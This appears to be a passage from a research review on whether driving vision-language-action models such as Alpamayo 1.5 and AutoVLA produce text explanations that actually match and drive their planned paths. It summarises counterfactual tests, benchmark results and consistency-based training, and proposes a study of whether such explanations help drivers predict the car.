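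Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, used recordings of real traffic. A model might react to any change in wording, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

effect of meaning = (change in path after a change of meaning) − (change in path after a paraphrase)

Reversing the decision stated in Alpamayo 1.5's text, for example from stopping for a pedestrian to driving on, moved the path by an average of 0.60 metres. Blanking out the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres, so the meaning of the text had about 18% of the effect of the images. For ORION and a model called AutoVLA, deleting the text or replacing it with dots generally mattered more than changing what it said.

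They also compared each model's stated direction with its planned path. AutoVLA's path matched its stated left or right in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's matched in only 71 of 155, no better than chance. The comparison used the side on which the path ended, so a slight move to the right on a road that bends left might count as a mismatch. Even so, for Alpamayo 1.5, the median endpoint of paths described as going left was only a centimetre from that of paths described as going right.

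A driver could usually tell from AutoVLA's text which way the car was about to go, although changing the text's meaning had little effect on the path. Alpamayo 1.5's text had more influence on the path but did not help predict whether the car would go left or right. A driver who only wants to know what happens next would therefore do better with AutoVLA. But its text and path match without either strongly controlling the other, so nothing ensures that they will still match in an unusual situation, when the driver most needs the warning.

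Altering images can reveal the same gap. Manalu and colleagues erased objects cited as reasons in the models' texts, such as a stopped truck. The new texts consistently left out the missing object, but the new paths didn't always match the new texts. *Seeing Is Not Steering* cites tests of an earlier Alpamayo model in which small changes to the image altered the car's actions, sometimes enough to cause a collision, while the stated reasons stayed the same.

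Knowing what matters in a scene doesn't guarantee good driving either. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions such as whether the car would still have gone if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. Among the ten driving models compared, those with better answers didn't plan more accurate paths in the altered situations, although such a small sample could easily miss a moderate link.

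### Can training make the reasons faithful?

Foutter and colleagues suspected that ordinary training does little to improve faithfulness, because it rewards a good path regardless of the text. They used 200 scenes to compare Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often planned a better path even when its text was the same or worse.

They therefore trained a model to write a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre before planning its path, and rewarded it when these fitted together. Their definition of a consistent explanation multiplies five checks, each worth 1 if the two things fit and 0 if they don't:

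consistency = R(scene, description) × R(description, justification) × R(justification, manoeuvre) × R(manoeuvre, path) × R(justification, path)

If one check fails, the product is zero. Suppose the text correctly describes a fallen tree, gives the clear next lane as the reason to change lanes, and states a lane change as the decision, but the path goes straight on. The last two checks fail, so the explanation counts as inconsistent.

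A second network estimated how well each pair fitted. This training raised the researchers' measure of faithfulness by 4% compared with the best existing method of matching text to action, and by 18% compared with training on the path alone. The model also responded more strongly to altered scenes, such as a road with an obstacle added.

Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass all five checks even when its explanation matches the path but played no part in producing it. This would matter less to a driver than an explanation that contradicts the path, though it would matter more to an engineer looking for the cause of a crash than to the driver.

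### Measuring whether drivers predict better

Most of this research measures what people think of an explanation or how well a model's text matches its path. Kopecka and colleagues asked how useful an explanation seemed. The questionnaires Hardin lists as suitable cover trust, perceived risk, and control and transparency. A driver could rate a car well on all of these measures and still fail to predict what it will do next.

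Fewer studies measure whether people's predictions are correct. Thellman and Ziemke did so in their robot experiments, but for a pointing arm rather than a car. Salehi and colleagues asked nine drivers what Autopilot would do, but didn't test whether any explanation improved their answers. Kenny and colleagues came closer. Their display corrected safety drivers' guesses about why the car had stopped, but it didn't explain the stops by the car's beliefs and goals.

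The frozen clips described above could directly test whether supplied explanations help drivers. One group would see earlier clips without explanations. A second would also read fluent reasons generated by the network, and a third would read reasons that researchers had checked by changing the scene and seeing how the car's path changed. The second and third groups would rate the explanations, and all three would then predict what the car would do in new clips. If the fluent reasons got the best ratings but the checked ones produced the best predictions, manufacturers who chose explanations by customer satisfaction would choose ones that were less useful for predicting the car.
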